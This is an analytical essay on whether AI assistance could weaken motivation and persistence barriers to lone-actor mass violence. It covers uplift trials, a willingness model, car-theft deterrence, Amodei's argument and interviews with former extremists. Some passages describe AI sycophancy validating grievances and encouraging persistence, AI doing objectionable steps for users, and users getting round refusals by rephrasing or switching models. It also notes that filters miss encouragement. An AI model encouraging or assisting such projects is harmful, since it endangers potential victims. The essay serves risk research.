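# Does AI assistance weaken the motivational and persistence barriers to harmful projects?

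## Motivation, effort and knowledge as separate barriers

Research on the misuse of artificial intelligence has dealt mostly with knowledge. Researchers typically study whether a chatbot can explain to an untrained person how to make something dangerous, and whether its explanation is better than what that person could find on the internet. But people who consider mass violence also need motivation and persistence. Some never want it enough to begin, and others begin but quit because the work is long, dull and full of setbacks. An AI system could change what these people do without giving them any dangerous information, by doing the dull parts for them or reassuring them when they are about to quit.

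The possibility matters most for lone actors, people who plan and carry out attacks without direction from a group. They have no group to share the chores, recruit someone with a missing skill or pressure them to continue when they waver.

### Five requirements, and a harpsichord

A harmful project of any length requires five things:

- intent, which means wanting the result enough to start and going on wanting it;
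- knowledge, in the sense of facts and instructions that someone can write down;
- practical skill, the ability to carry out the instructions and to notice when something is going wrong;
- resources, such as money, materials, equipment, a place to work and free time;
- persistence through tedium and failure until the thing works.

Skill is separate from knowledge because written instructions leave out so much, and the missing part is usually called tacit knowledge. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), a post by Anthropic, which develops large language models (LLMs), gives the example of the subtle visual cues a laboratory worker uses to judge how a reaction is going. The post also lists "actor persistence", tacit knowledge and access to materials as real-world factors that trials of written planning do not capture.

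Harpsichord kits are a harmless example of a project that can stall even when the builder has nearly everything needed. In the 1960s the New York builder Wolfgang Zuckermann sold a box of pre-cut parts with directions for $150, when a finished instrument from his shop cost $800. According to *Harpsichord In America*, a history of the instrument's revival, assembly took an estimated 100 to 150 hours of spare time, and Zuckermann had sold some 10,000 kits by 1969. A competitor, Frank Hubbard, included 103 pages of directions with his kits. Buyers had shown intent by paying, and the box supplied the knowledge and most of the resources, but some buyers may have lacked the skill. One professional builder, who had to rebuild three botched kits, said the work took "a certain cabinet making talent".

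At least one customer had that talent and stopped anyway. Zuckermann's *SOLD: Zuckermann French Double*, the workshop's sales page for a large French model, describes how he bought the parts in the early 1980s, built the case beautifully and then "gave up the project for many years". He evidently still wanted a harpsichord, because he eventually paid the workshop to decorate the instrument, string it and finish the action. He seems to have lacked persistence, but the page gives no reason, and he may have reached the limit of his ability, since stringing and voicing require different skills from joinery. Another kit from the same decade came back to the workshop in perfect condition and "never assembled", according to the page *SOLD: 2023 Zuckermann Shop-Made*. We don't know whether its owner lost interest or dreaded the work.

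### Wanting to stop and being unable to go on

Those two guesses correspond to two kinds of barrier. A motivational barrier is anything that stops a person from wanting to start or continue, such as moral reluctance, doubt about success or loss of interest. An effort barrier is the time, tedium and repeated failure a project demands, which can stop even someone who wants to finish it and could learn how. An owner who decides he would rather have a guitar has met a motivational barrier. If he still wants the harpsichord but cannot face another evening of stringing, he has met an effort barrier. The two barriers reinforce each other, since repeated failure makes success look less likely, and doubt about success weakens the wish to continue.

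Persistence is how long, or through how many failures, a person keeps working before giving up. Hours alone are a poor measure of it. Dean, in a newsletter on the psychology of persistence, quotes a standard definition that includes carrying on "in spite of obstacles, difficulties, or discouragement", and points out that someone who keeps at an easy or enjoyable task hasn't had to overcome anything. So if an AI assistant makes a task pleasant, people may stay at it longer without having become more persistent.

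For groups of people, two quantities are useful. The perseverance rate is the fraction of people who, having started, are willing to continue for at least a given time. The quitting hazard is the chance that a person still working at a given moment gives up in the next short interval. The hazard determines the rate. If a fixed fraction h of those still working quits each week, the perseverance rate after t weeks is

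P(t) = (1 − h)^t

If 5% of the people still working on a project quit each week, a rate invented for illustration, about 26% of those who started would still be working after 26 weeks and about 7% after 52. The length of a harmful project can therefore protect against its completion even when no single step is very hard. A real quit rate would be unlikely to stay constant and might, for example, jump after a failed attempt. The calculation would then multiply together a different continuation rate for each week.

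### Abandonment, arrest and failure

Abandonment means ending a project by choice before it succeeds. This includes quitting for fear of arrest. A project can also end because police stop the person or because the person attempts it and fails, but only abandonment is direct evidence about motivation and effort.

Records of terrorist plots tend not to separate these endings clearly. *The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023) sorts ideologically motivated plots in the United States into successful, foiled and failed. It calls a plot foiled if an outsider such as the police, an informant or a relative prevented it, and failed if it came to nothing through the plotters' own actions. The failed category therefore includes both plotters who decided to abandon an attack and plotters whose weapon did not work. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), a brief from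 START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, also puts mechanical mistakes and changes of intention under "failed". In contrast, the terrorism researcher Petter Nesser counts a plotter's change of heart as one of the ways in which a plot is foiled, in a lecture on the University of Oslo's *foiled plots the untapped data resource* page. *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism* defines plot attrition as the tendency of plots to derail "due to police intervention or other factors", so a high attrition figure could reflect good policing, weak resolve or any mixture of the two.

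People who quit early leave even less trace. Jensen and colleagues count a plot only if someone took at least one concrete step, such as trying to acquire a weapon, and was then arrested, charged or convicted. Someone who prepared for a month and then gave up would normally be missing from their data. They do keep a comparison group of people who made threats but never acted on them, because they separate radicalisation (coming to hold extreme beliefs) from mobilisation (moving from intent to preparation). Motivational barriers can work at both stages. Effort barriers work mainly after preparation has begun, although the prospect of the work may put some people off before then.

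Weapon substitution, or dropping a difficult method of attack for an easier one, further complicates the count. The person has abandoned a project but still intends to attack. Anyone who studies only one type of weapon will see someone give up, although the potential victims may be no safer.

### What an uplift trial measures

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with AI than with other available tools, such as the internet. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, quotes a similar definition, but usage varies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Safety Institute tied the term to harmful tasks and bad actors, while OpenAI has applied it to the improvement of one model version over another, a comparison that doesn't involve human performance.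 *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the label "human uplift study" a misnomer because access to AI may not improve anyone's performance.

An uplift trial randomly gives some participants access to AI and compares their results with those of participants without it. Random assignment makes the comparison fair. If participants chose for themselves, the more motivated ones might choose AI, and researchers would then mistake the effect of motivation for an effect of AI. Participants are often novices, people with no training or practical experience in the task, because a common worry is that AI could give such people abilities that once took years of study.

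*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind. The researchers assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five laboratory tasks. Participants received goals without instructions and could try each task as often as they liked. They succeeded at a task if a sample they submitted met a measurable criterion, and the staff who assessed samples did not know which group they came from. The researchers counted people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as not having completed the work.

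That rule is sound for measuring what AI access does for everyone who receives it, but it hides much of what matters for studying persistence. Participants may fail to finish for reasons as different as boredom and bad luck, and all of them count as zero. Someone who left in the second week gets the same score as someone who failed on the last afternoon after a dozen attempts. Hong and colleagues warn that a yes-or-no outcome misses partial progress, and they also recorded attempts, times and intermediate steps.

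The trial also supplied several of the five requirements. It provided the laboratory and materials, and it paid participants by the hour with a bonus for completing the protocol, so part of their motivation came from the study. None of them had to hide what they were doing or overcome a reluctance to kill. Written trials test persistence even less. In the planning trials that Anthropic describes, participants had up to two days to draft a document, so they had little time to become discouraged.

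### Three routes to the same success rate

AI can raise a project's success rate in at least three ways. It can teach people, so that they make fewer mistakes. It can do part of the work for them (delegation), so that they need less persistence. It can also provide encouragement, which means anything it says that makes them more willing to start or continue, including praise, validation and reassurance after failure.

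The invented project from earlier has a quitting hazard of 5% a week. If it takes 52 weeks and everyone who stays to the end succeeds, about 7 people in 100 finish without AI. The table shows what happens with each kind of help on its own.

| What the AI changes | Weeks of work | Weekly quitting hazard | People who finish, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52 | 5% | 7 |
| Teaching halves the time lost to mistakes and practice | 26 | 5% | 26 |
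| Delegation removes half the work | 26 | 5% | 26 |
| Encouragement halves the hazard | 52 | 2.5% | 27 |

No trial of realistic size could distinguish the last three rows by their success rates, even though the people in them differ in what they know. Those who learned could probably repeat the work without AI, whereas those who delegated might be unable to. The encouraged group did a full year's work and may know more than either of the others. Similarly, a listener cannot tell from the sound of the finished French harpsichord who strung it.

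Methodologists discuss this as a problem of construct validity, which is whether a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI may raise scores without raising human capability in the domain. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and recommends replacing formal hypothesis tests with a detailed description of how uplift occurs. Dropping the tests is probably a mistake, because a description cannot show whether a difference between two groups is larger than chance would explain. But a trial that recorded only success would miss how the uplift occurs.

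Whether a safeguard works can depend on how the AI helps. Anthropic uses automated filters that block a narrow class of potentially harmful information. These filters can interfere with teaching, and with delegation when the delegated work is technical. They would not catch a message telling a discouraged person that everyone fails at first, because it contains no such information.

### Two questions and the evidence for them

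Nobody can directly test whether AI assistance lowers the motivational and effort barriers to harmful projects, because that would mean giving AI to half of a group of would-be attackers and waiting to see what each half does. The available evidence is therefore indirect and fragmentary.

There are theoretical reasons to expect an effect. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI could give destructive ability to people who have so far had only the motive. Interviews with former extremists help explain why people stop, but they rely on memory and on what people are willing to admit. Records of plots cover many more cases but contain little about people's reasons. Histories of long illegal projects describe tedium and failure in detail, though mostly for projects that became famous. Expert estimates use judgement where evidence is missing. For example, *Dual Use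 AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, converts test results into estimates of risk, and outside experts and experienced forecasters reviewed it.

Experiments on ordinary users can isolate how AI affects people's willingness to keep working, but the tasks are harmless. Laboratory trials with novices involve tasks closer to the technical work of a harmful project, but the participants are paid to take part. Only the real cases, in which attackers and criminals used chatbots or AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), involve harmful intent, and no one can observe what the same people would have done without the AI.

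## How AI could change the decision to start and to continue

Criminologists often describe the decision to commit a crime as a comparison between what the offender expects to gain and what he expects to lose. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, write the comparison as a formula. A crime becomes more likely when

p × benefits > (1 − p) × costs

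Here p is the chance of success as the offender sees it, and the costs are those of failing, chiefly arrest and punishment. The formula suits a hijacking, which is over fairly quickly. A project that takes months has a further cost, the work itself, which the person pays whether or not the project succeeds. A version that includes it is

W = (p × V) − E − R

W is the person's willingness to go on. They start if W is above zero and continue for as long as it stays there. The other terms are:

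- p, the perceived chance of success, which may be far from the true one;
- V, what success is worth to the person, whether the reward is money, revenge, fame or a cause, less any moral reluctance about the result;
- E, the effort still to come, including tedium, expected failures and any step the person finds repugnant to carry out;
- R, the risk, meaning the chance of arrest or injury multiplied by how bad that would be.

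As an invented example, suppose someone values success at 100 and estimates the chance of success at 30%, the effort at 25 and the risk at 10. W is then 30 − 35 = −5, so they never start. If an AI system halved their effort, W would rise to 7.5. If it only persuaded them that their chance was 40%, W would rise to 5, and they would start even though the project was no easier.

The same sum can also explain why people quit. Only the remaining effort counts, so a project looks more worthwhile as the work gets done, unless something goes wrong. For example, a keener person who values success at 150 starts with W at 10. Halfway through the work, W has risen to 22.5. Then an attempt fails, they lower their estimated chance of success from 30% to 10%, W drops to −7.5, and they quit. If someone had convinced them that such failures are normal and that their chance was still 20%, W would have been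 7.5 and they would have continued. For a fanatic who values success at 1,000, W starts at 265 and halving the effort hardly matters, so effort barriers mainly deter people who are less committed.

Few people planning violence do this arithmetic, and some quit from exhaustion or continue from stubbornness. The model still helps sort out what AI might do, because each kind of influence should change a particular term. It also exposes a gap in the standard risk formula. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses that formula, which multiplies the number of attempts by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm it would do, with AI raising the chance of success. But if AI also raises W, more people will try. Doubling both the number of attempts and the success rate would quadruple the risk, but an uplift trial would detect only the change in success rate, because the researchers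 decide how many people try.

### Does effort deter crime?

If effort holds people back, making a crime take more effort should make it less common. Situational crime prevention is based on this idea. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Situational Crime Prevention* describes it as measures that reduce opportunities for crime, for example by increasing the effort or risk that offenders perceive. Some of the best evidence for it comes from car theft.

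An engine immobiliser blocks a car's electrical circuits when the key is not in the ignition, which prevents hot-wiring. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998. In *The Engine Immobilizer*, van Ours and Vollaard (2013) treated the rule as a natural experiment, because whether a car had the device depended on when it was built, not on how attractive it was to thieves. They compared theft rates in the Netherlands for 24 models from 1995 to 2008, allowing for the car's age and the calendar year. A standard immobiliser cut a car's risk of theft by 72%. Theft of older cars without one rose by about 26%, although that estimate is imprecise, so the net fall was 46%. The published version, *The engine immobiliser*, puts the net fall at 40%.

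Thieves could still take a protected car by stealing the key or hauling the car away on a truck. Evidently many decided it wasn't worth the trouble. About ten years after the immobiliser appeared, some thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics, but van Ours and Vollaard point out that this takes preparation and technical knowledge, which makes it especially hard for occasional offenders. The immobiliser therefore raised both the skill and the effort needed for a theft, and even this unusually clean study can't separate their effects.

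The usual objection to situational prevention is that offenders who meet an obstacle will commit a different crime, which is called displacement. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, examined 574 observations from 102 evaluations of prevention projects. They found displacement in 26% of the observations and the opposite, a fall in crime beyond what the project had targeted, in 27%. Where displacement occurred, it was smaller on average than the gain from the project. Even strongly motivated acts can depend on how easy they are. As suppliers made household gas less poisonous, the suicide rate in England and Wales fell by about 30%, because few people turned to other methods. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, argued that crime probably depends on opportunity too, since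 most of it has weaker motives than suicide.

Terrorism may be an exception. Cynthia Lum and colleagues reviewed five studies of airport security. According to a summary on CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates prevention practices, metal detectors and tighter screening cut hijackings by about six per measurement period. But other attacks, such as bombings and hostage-takings, rose by nearly seven, and the combined effect was not statistically significant. In a study of hijackings around the world, Dugan and colleagues found that security measures reduced attempts by people without terrorist aims but had no significant effect on attempts by terrorists. The model predicts this if terrorists value success very highly. These findings relate only loosely to effort, though, because metal detectors mostly raise the chance of getting caught.

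All of these studies concern crimes that became harder, whereas the worry about AI is that it will make crimes easier. The effects may not be symmetrical. A thief who tries to hot-wire a protected car learns at once that the job has become harder, but someone who dismissed a project years ago may never find out that it has become easier. The effect of AI also depends on whether a lone actor contemplating mass violence behaves more like an occasional car thief or a committed terrorist. If such a person behaves more like the thief, the effort required today is a strong deterrent, and much of that deterrence could be lost if AI reduces the effort.

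### Four ways AI could raise willingness

Delegation lowers E because an assistant can read the dull material, keep the records and work out why something failed. It helps less where the tedium is physical. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that some stages of a biological project involve physical barriers that AI affects less, although laboratory automation could turn some of these into problems of information. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is difficult to assess how far material barriers still constrain people who seek such weapons. Delegation could matter a great deal if people quit because of the reading and planning, but a chatbot can do little if they quit because of repetitive manual work. A good test would give one group an AI that only explains and another group an AI that also does some of the work. If the second group spent fewer hours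 on the task and more of them finished, delegation would explain the difference. If they spent the saved hours checking and repairing the AI's work, or quit at the manual steps as often as before, the channel would be weak.

Even bad advice can raise p, the perceived chance of success. A confident but mistaken plan may lead someone to start a project that will fail. That would raise the number of attempts while lowering the share that succeed, and a failed attempt can still hurt people. Hijackings offer some evidence that perceived success matters. Dugan and colleagues report an earlier analysis by the sociologist Robert Holden of hijackings in the United States between 1968 and 1972. Each successful hijacking for transport led on average to 0.75 further attempts, with a median delay of 60 days, and each successful one for extortion led to two. Unsuccessful hijackings had no such effect.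 News of a success may have taught people a method as well as raised their hopes, so the figures don't isolate the effect of belief. Researchers could isolate it by asking people to estimate their chances before and after they consult an AI, and then seeing who starts. The theory would be in doubt if the estimates rose and nobody acted on them, or if the estimates fell because a detailed plan showed people how much they had underestimated the difficulty.

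Encouragement from an AI system may make a harmful goal seem more justified or the next attempt easier to face. AI systems are known to agree with users or flatter them too much, a tendency called sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, even when the users mentioned manipulation or deception. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. This is good evidence that a chatbot can make someone more certain about a grievance, but much weaker evidence about persistence, because nobody in the experiments had to keep working at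 anything. A direct test would keep the technical content of the answers the same, vary only the tone, and count how many people try again after a failure. Encouragement might make no difference, or it might even satisfy people enough that they talk about the project instead of doing it.

AI could weaken moral reluctance by distancing people from the act. People often balk at a particular step, such as lying to a supplier or choosing a victim, and an AI could perform that step for them. This is plausible for small dishonesties, because people in experiments have cheated more when they delegated a task to a machine than when they did it themselves. It doesn't apply to someone who objects to the result, since people would still die whoever performed the step. To separate the effect of distance from that of saved effort, researchers could have an AI perform an objectionable step that takes a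 person only a few seconds. If more people then went ahead, saved effort would be an unlikely explanation. If the number didn't change, the reluctance was probably about the result (V).

### Ways AI could lower it

Refusals add effort, because the person has to rephrase the request, find another model or go back to searching alone. A refusal may also remind them that others consider the project wrong and that someone could be watching. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a commentary on an essay by Amodei, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that determined people can get around any safeguard but that most bad actors won't bother, so making misuse "sufficiently hard and annoying" works in practice. He doesn't think it will work indefinitely. AI companies could test his claim by checking their records to see whether most users drop the subject for good after a refusal. However, each company sees only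 its own product, and a user who seems to have stopped may have gone to a competitor.

Discouragement lowers p or V. An accurate AI adviser would have to tell most novices that a difficult project will probably fail, and a patient one might get an angry person to talk about the grievance instead of the plan. The same experiment on tone that measures encouragement could measure this effect. Outside an experiment, it would be almost impossible to observe, because there is no crime to investigate when a chatbot talks someone out of violence.

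Wrong answers raise E and, after causing a few failures, also lower p. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a report from early 2026, exercises at Google and Anthropic showed that models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices through sycophancy, a lack of detail and poor strategic judgement. Sycophancy can therefore raise a novice's willingness while lowering their real chance of success. Models have improved quickly since then, so this protection has probably shrunk. In a trial, any remaining protection would appear as extra hours spent on steps where the AI had given bad advice, followed by more people quitting.

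AI could move R in either direction. A user who asks a company's chatbot for help leaves a record that the company can inspect. *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (CBS News, September 2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. But an AI may also replace a human helper, and human helpers sometimes go to the police. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer avoids both dangers. The risk of exposure also deters only people who know about it, although exposure can lead to the arrest of those who don't. If deterrence works, people with something to hide should avoid monitored services once they learn about the monitoring. If they keep typing their plans into ordinary chatbots, monitoring may help the police catch them but does little to discourage them.

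Finally, AI makes simpler attacks easier too. A person choosing between methods will tend to pick the one with the highest W, so they may still choose a simpler method even when a difficult one has become better than doing nothing. Olvera, who interviewed biosecurity professionals for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, argues that people who want to cause harm weigh benefits against drawbacks, and that biological weapons are worse than conventional ones for almost any purpose because they are slower, harder to make and harder to control. AI helps with planning and coordination for every kind of attack, so it doesn't yet change the comparison much. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, asks why a disturbed loner would take on a biological weapons project when he could buy a rifle.

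The argument is strong on control, because saving effort does not make an uncontrollable weapon controllable. It is weaker on effort. If a difficult attack takes 40 units of effort and an easy one takes 4, an AI that halves both saves 20 on the first and only 2 on the second. The easy attack still takes less work, but the gap shrinks from 36 units to 18. AI assistance could therefore favour weapon substitution at first and slowly undermine it later. Olvera's view would be supported if people who use AI while considering several methods settled on simpler ones than people without it. Even if she is right, the result is reassuring only about the difficult weapons, because the number of simpler attacks could go up.

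### Amodei's argument

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei combines these ideas into a warning. Large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability, he writes, and the two may be negatively correlated. Someone able to cause a biological catastrophe today is probably highly educated, stable and disciplined, with a promising career and a lot to lose. Such people seldom want to kill strangers, and exceptions such as the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski become famous because they are so unusual. Amodei thinks AI would break the correlation because it could give a disturbed loner who wants to kill, but lacks "the discipline or skill" to do it, the capability of a trained virologist. He suspects that many such people exist and thinks that sooner or later one of them would act.

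*Dark Speculation* (2025) attributes the same argument, without the point about discipline, to the AI risk analyst Holden Karnofsky. In his version, people who know how to make a biological weapon are rarely the people who want to use one, but AI could let the second group acquire the skills of the first.

The lack of overlap between ability and motive is easy to accept, but it's hard to show that the two are negatively correlated. Transformer observes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, and that the deadliest biological attack in modern American history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Biologists might be unusually peaceable, or it might be that hardly anyone wants to carry out such an attack. Twenty-five years of graduates at that rate is about 250,000 people, so if one person in a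 million had the motive, whatever their education, the expected number among those graduates would be 0.25. Amodei's conclusion holds either way, because AI would extend the ability to a much larger population. But the size of the danger then depends on how common the motive is, and we can't learn much about that from the record of trained biologists.

Amodei also considers the evidence that many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to contradict him. He replies that this is a selection effect, because if a successful attack takes great ability, those who succeed will be capable people, even if capable people rarely have the motive. He predicts that without the limit on ability, less capable people would start to carry out such attacks, as they already do with school shootings. The selection effect is real, but school shootings need little technical ability and also much less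 work than building a biological weapon, so they can't show whether people would take up a project that needed little ability but a great deal of work.

AI could increase the danger more by removing the need for patience than by supplying skill. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people want to carry out a long and difficult attack. Ten of them have the skill and 50 have the patience. Acquiring the skill takes years of study, so assume that all ten skilled people are also patient. Without AI, ten people could carry out the attack. An AI that gave everyone the skill would raise that number to 50. An AI that also did so much of the work that patience no longer mattered would raise it to 1,000.

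Amodei describes two different kinds of help. When he discusses biology, he compares the AI to technical support that walks an average person through a complicated process over weeks or months. That supplies skill, and perhaps some encouragement, but the person still has to do the work. When he defines "powerful AI" earlier in the essay, he describes a system that can complete tasks lasting weeks on its own, order materials and direct experiments. Such a system could make up for a lack of discipline. His claim about the undisciplined loner is therefore persuasive for AI that does the work itself, but he gives little reason to believe it of AI that only guides a person.

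Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more concerned about sophisticated actors than about novices. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange says the real danger lies with people of middling ability. Such people may already have got through years of training, so they wouldn't need AI to keep them disciplined.

### The patience objection and his replies

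Amodei says the best objection to his argument is that bad actors may not use the ability AI gives them. He writes that most are disturbed and unpredictable, and that a biological attack might not appeal to them because it could infect the attacker and doesn't suit military-style fantasies. Even with an AI as guide, the months-long process may also require "an amount of patience that most disturbed individuals simply don't have".

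He then calls this "very flimsy protection" and gives several reasons, some of which concern patience and some of which do not.

Amodei says the motives of disturbed loners can change for any reason or none. Murderers copy one another, he notes, so serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became more common later, without any new technology to explain the shift. This answers the objection that biological attacks are unappealing, but not the one about patience. A stronger wish to kill raises V and can outweigh some effort. But a motive that arises for no reason can also disappear that way, and a long project needs one that lasts. If a motive has a one in five chance of lapsing each month, only about a quarter of the people who have it will still have it after six months. Amodei adds that attackers have already used AI models, though not in biology. Those cases, too,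 are evidence that such people will consult a chatbot, but not that they will work with one for months.

Ideologically motivated terrorists do have patience, and Amodei gives the example of the hijackers of 11 September 2001, who spent a great deal of time and effort on their plot. This reply answers the objection directly and is consistent with the finding that security measures did not deter terrorist hijackers. But the example concerns a group rather than a loner, and the hijackers had an organisation to finance and direct them. Such an organisation lacks skill, so AI could be very dangerous in its hands without changing anyone's persistence. Mauroni doubts that the threat exists in this form and challenges those who warn of it to name one existing terrorist group with such ambitions.

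His last reply is that even if the motive is extremely rare, it "only has to materialize once", and over millions of people and several years he sees a serious risk of a major attack. Mowshowitz agrees that few people try and that most of them are bad at it, but he points out that the damage from such incidents is very unevenly distributed, so the first competent attempt could be a catastrophe.

That is a good reason to care about small probabilities, but patience still matters because it helps determine how small the probability is. Suppose 10,000 people have the motive and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing an attack. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If tedium stops nine out of ten of those who would otherwise have succeeded, the chance falls to about 10%. That is a large reduction, though not one to rely on alone when millions of lives are at stake, and an AI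 that removed the tedium would reverse it. Whether the real fraction is nine in ten or one in ten is an empirical question, and Luca Righetti of GovAI has collected some numerical estimates. Amodei offers no evidence about it beyond his impression of what disturbed people are like.

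## Why extremists stop short of mass violence: interviews and plot records

*Why Radicalization Fails* (Simi and Windisch, 2018) draws on long interviews with former extremists to identify five barriers to mass casualty violence, meaning attacks such as bombings and shooting rampages rather than beatings and stabbings. The barriers are a belief that mass violence would damage the cause, a preference for fighting face to face, changes in focus and availability, conflict inside the group, and moral apprehension.

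An earlier version of the study, *Recruitment and Radicalization among US Far-Right Terrorists* (Simi, Windisch and Sporer, 2016), describes interviews with 34 former members of white supremacist groups. Pete Simi started with people he knew from years of fieldwork among far-right extremists and with former extremists who had spoken in public, then asked each of them to suggest others (snowball sampling). Most interviews lasted three to six hours and ran from the person's earliest memories to their exit from the movement. The researchers then looked for recurring themes in the transcripts. None of the 34 had carried out a mass casualty attack, but the researchers classed 30 of them as violent extremists. The project has since grown to include 102 former extremists, according to Simi's *Desistance from Right-Wing Extremism*.

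### Five barriers

Six of the 34 had joined groups that condemned large-scale violence as bad for the cause. A man the researchers call Jake said his group turned away violent recruits because they would bring trouble with federal agents and put off the ordinary white people it hoped to win over. Ben, from a different group, said members could expect a beating only for giving the organisation a bad name.

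Eleven preferred to hurt people at close quarters, which a bomb would not have let them do. Scott and Chase thought guns were unmanly, and Chase spoke of the "rush" he got from beating someone. Stanley wanted to look his victims in the eye.

Changes in focus and availability mean that something else took over the person's life or used up their free time. For 12 people it was alcohol or drugs. Jeremy told his group that he was using cocaine and liked it better than their movement. For 13 it was personal obligations, most often children. Chase once considered assassinating President Clinton, but he told nobody and never got beyond thinking about it. He says his attention was on his children.

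Conflict inside the movement affected 15 people. Chester had expected everyone to be on the same side, but he remembered concerts that always ended with somebody fighting over a girlfriend. Abby had a theory that the infighting used up violence that would otherwise have reached outsiders. Eight people also complained of hypocrisy, such as heavy drug use in a movement that officially forbade it.

Moral apprehension was the most common barrier, found in 18 people. Keith carried a bomb into a church, planning what he believed would be the largest attack of its kind in American history. Then he "saw the people, and saw the damage that could occur", and did not go through with it. Blake had once tried to hit someone with a truck, but said he had never really wanted to kill anyone.

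These accounts are memories from people who have since left the movement, and a former extremist may find it easier to recall a troubled conscience than cowardice or laziness. Nobody interviewed had gone ahead with a mass attack, so the interviews can't show that attackers lack these barriers. Simi and colleagues point out that parenthood did not prevent the attack in San Bernardino, California. The counts also don't show which barrier was strongest, since 21 of the 34 people had met more than one.

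Another difficulty is that few of the 34 had a plan to abandon. Many said they had been open to mass violence, but Simi and colleagues conclude that it never appears to have been an option for people in this sample. Keith is an obvious exception, but for most of the others, the barriers explain why they never started planning.

### The absence of tedium

The five barriers do not include tedium or repeated technical failure. We can infer little from their absence about whether they matter, because hardly anyone in the sample had begun the kind of project in which they would arise. Evidence on tedium has to come from people who did begin long projects, such as members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik.

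Of the five, the change in focus and availability is closest to an effort barrier, since the person may still want the result but cannot do the sustained work. Simi and colleagues argue that heavy drinking and drug use take up time that could be spent planning and damage the mental skills that planning requires. Extremists might discuss political violence while drunk, but the discussion rarely led to anything once they were sober. Freddie, a former skinhead, said his group was sober for planned violence and drunk for spontaneous violence.

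Family life is harder to classify. Richard and his fiancée had five children between them, and he also had a job and money problems. He said he had to step back from the movement "for a little while", and he seems to have been short of time. Toby said that after his son was born in 1990 the movement became "less and less of a focus", which sounds more like a loss of interest. Someone like Richard faces an effort barrier and someone like Toby a motivational one, although the researchers put both cases under the same heading.

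Some interviewees also described feeling burned out, by which Simi and colleagues mean exhaustion after repeated fights with other white supremacists, rather than boredom with a long task. Simi found this burnout among people who had been involved in a great deal of violence.

### Comparing people who attacked with people who did not

The interviews had no comparison group, but *Understanding (non)involvement in terrorist violence* (Schuurman and Carthy, 2023) compared 103 radicalised people in Europe and North America who became involved in terrorist violence with 103 who did not. Half of the 206 were jihadists and half were right-wing extremists. According to the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *Why does radicalization usually not lead to terrorist violence?*, the researchers coded each person on 159 variables, using news reports, court records, academic publications, interviews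 with former extremists and Dutch police files.

The strongest risk factors were access to weapons and alignment with a group or movement that relied exclusively on violence. Extremists were less likely to engage in terrorist violence if they had raised children while radicalised, had more self-control, or belonged to an extremist group that was willing to use other methods. The researchers had not expected belonging to an extremist group to be protective. They explain that a group that also sees value in recruitment, fundraising or elections gives its members alternatives to violence. Such groups also tend to know that organising for terrorism usually ends in death or a long prison sentence, and many extremists are unwilling to take that risk.

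Two of these findings agree with the interviews. Jake's group restrained its members in the way Schuurman and Carthy describe, and children were the most common personal obligation among Simi's interviewees. This agreement adds some support because the studies used different methods, although both rely partly on what former extremists say about themselves.

The result on self-control bears on Amodei's suspicion that people who want to kill strangers usually lack discipline. If extremists who turn to violence have less self-control than those who don't, they should also be worse at long projects, and an AI that did the work for them would remove an obstacle. But terrorist violence includes shootings and stabbings, which require little patience, so the comparison may show only that impulsive people are more likely to commit attacks of that kind. To test Amodei's claim, researchers would need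 to compare people who planned long, difficult attacks with people who planned simple ones.

The findings also call for caution because journalists and courts examine an attacker's life much more closely than the life of someone who did nothing. A coder who knows that a person attacked may also be more likely to see poor self-control in the record. Access to weapons could be a result of violent intent, because someone who has decided to attack will try to get a weapon. Many of the 103 people who stayed out of violence may never have planned an attack, so the group can't be treated as people who gave up a plan.

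### Averted shootings

Research on school and mass shootings tends to start with attacks that somebody else prevented rather than with planners who changed their minds, even though many would-be attackers have friends and classmates who can later describe what happened. Jensen and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Sarteschi of 57 thwarted mass homicides between 1993 and 2014, which recorded the offenders' ages, mental health and references to infamous shooters. It found that friends, relatives and others close to the offender were important in uncovering the plans.

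That is useful for prevention but provides little evidence about abandonment. Each plan in the study was discovered in time, so nobody can know whether the planner would have gone through with it. Some planners may already have been wavering. Someone who tells a friend about a planned attack could be asking to be stopped, but could also be boasting or trying to recruit. The study also excludes plans that nobody else knew about.

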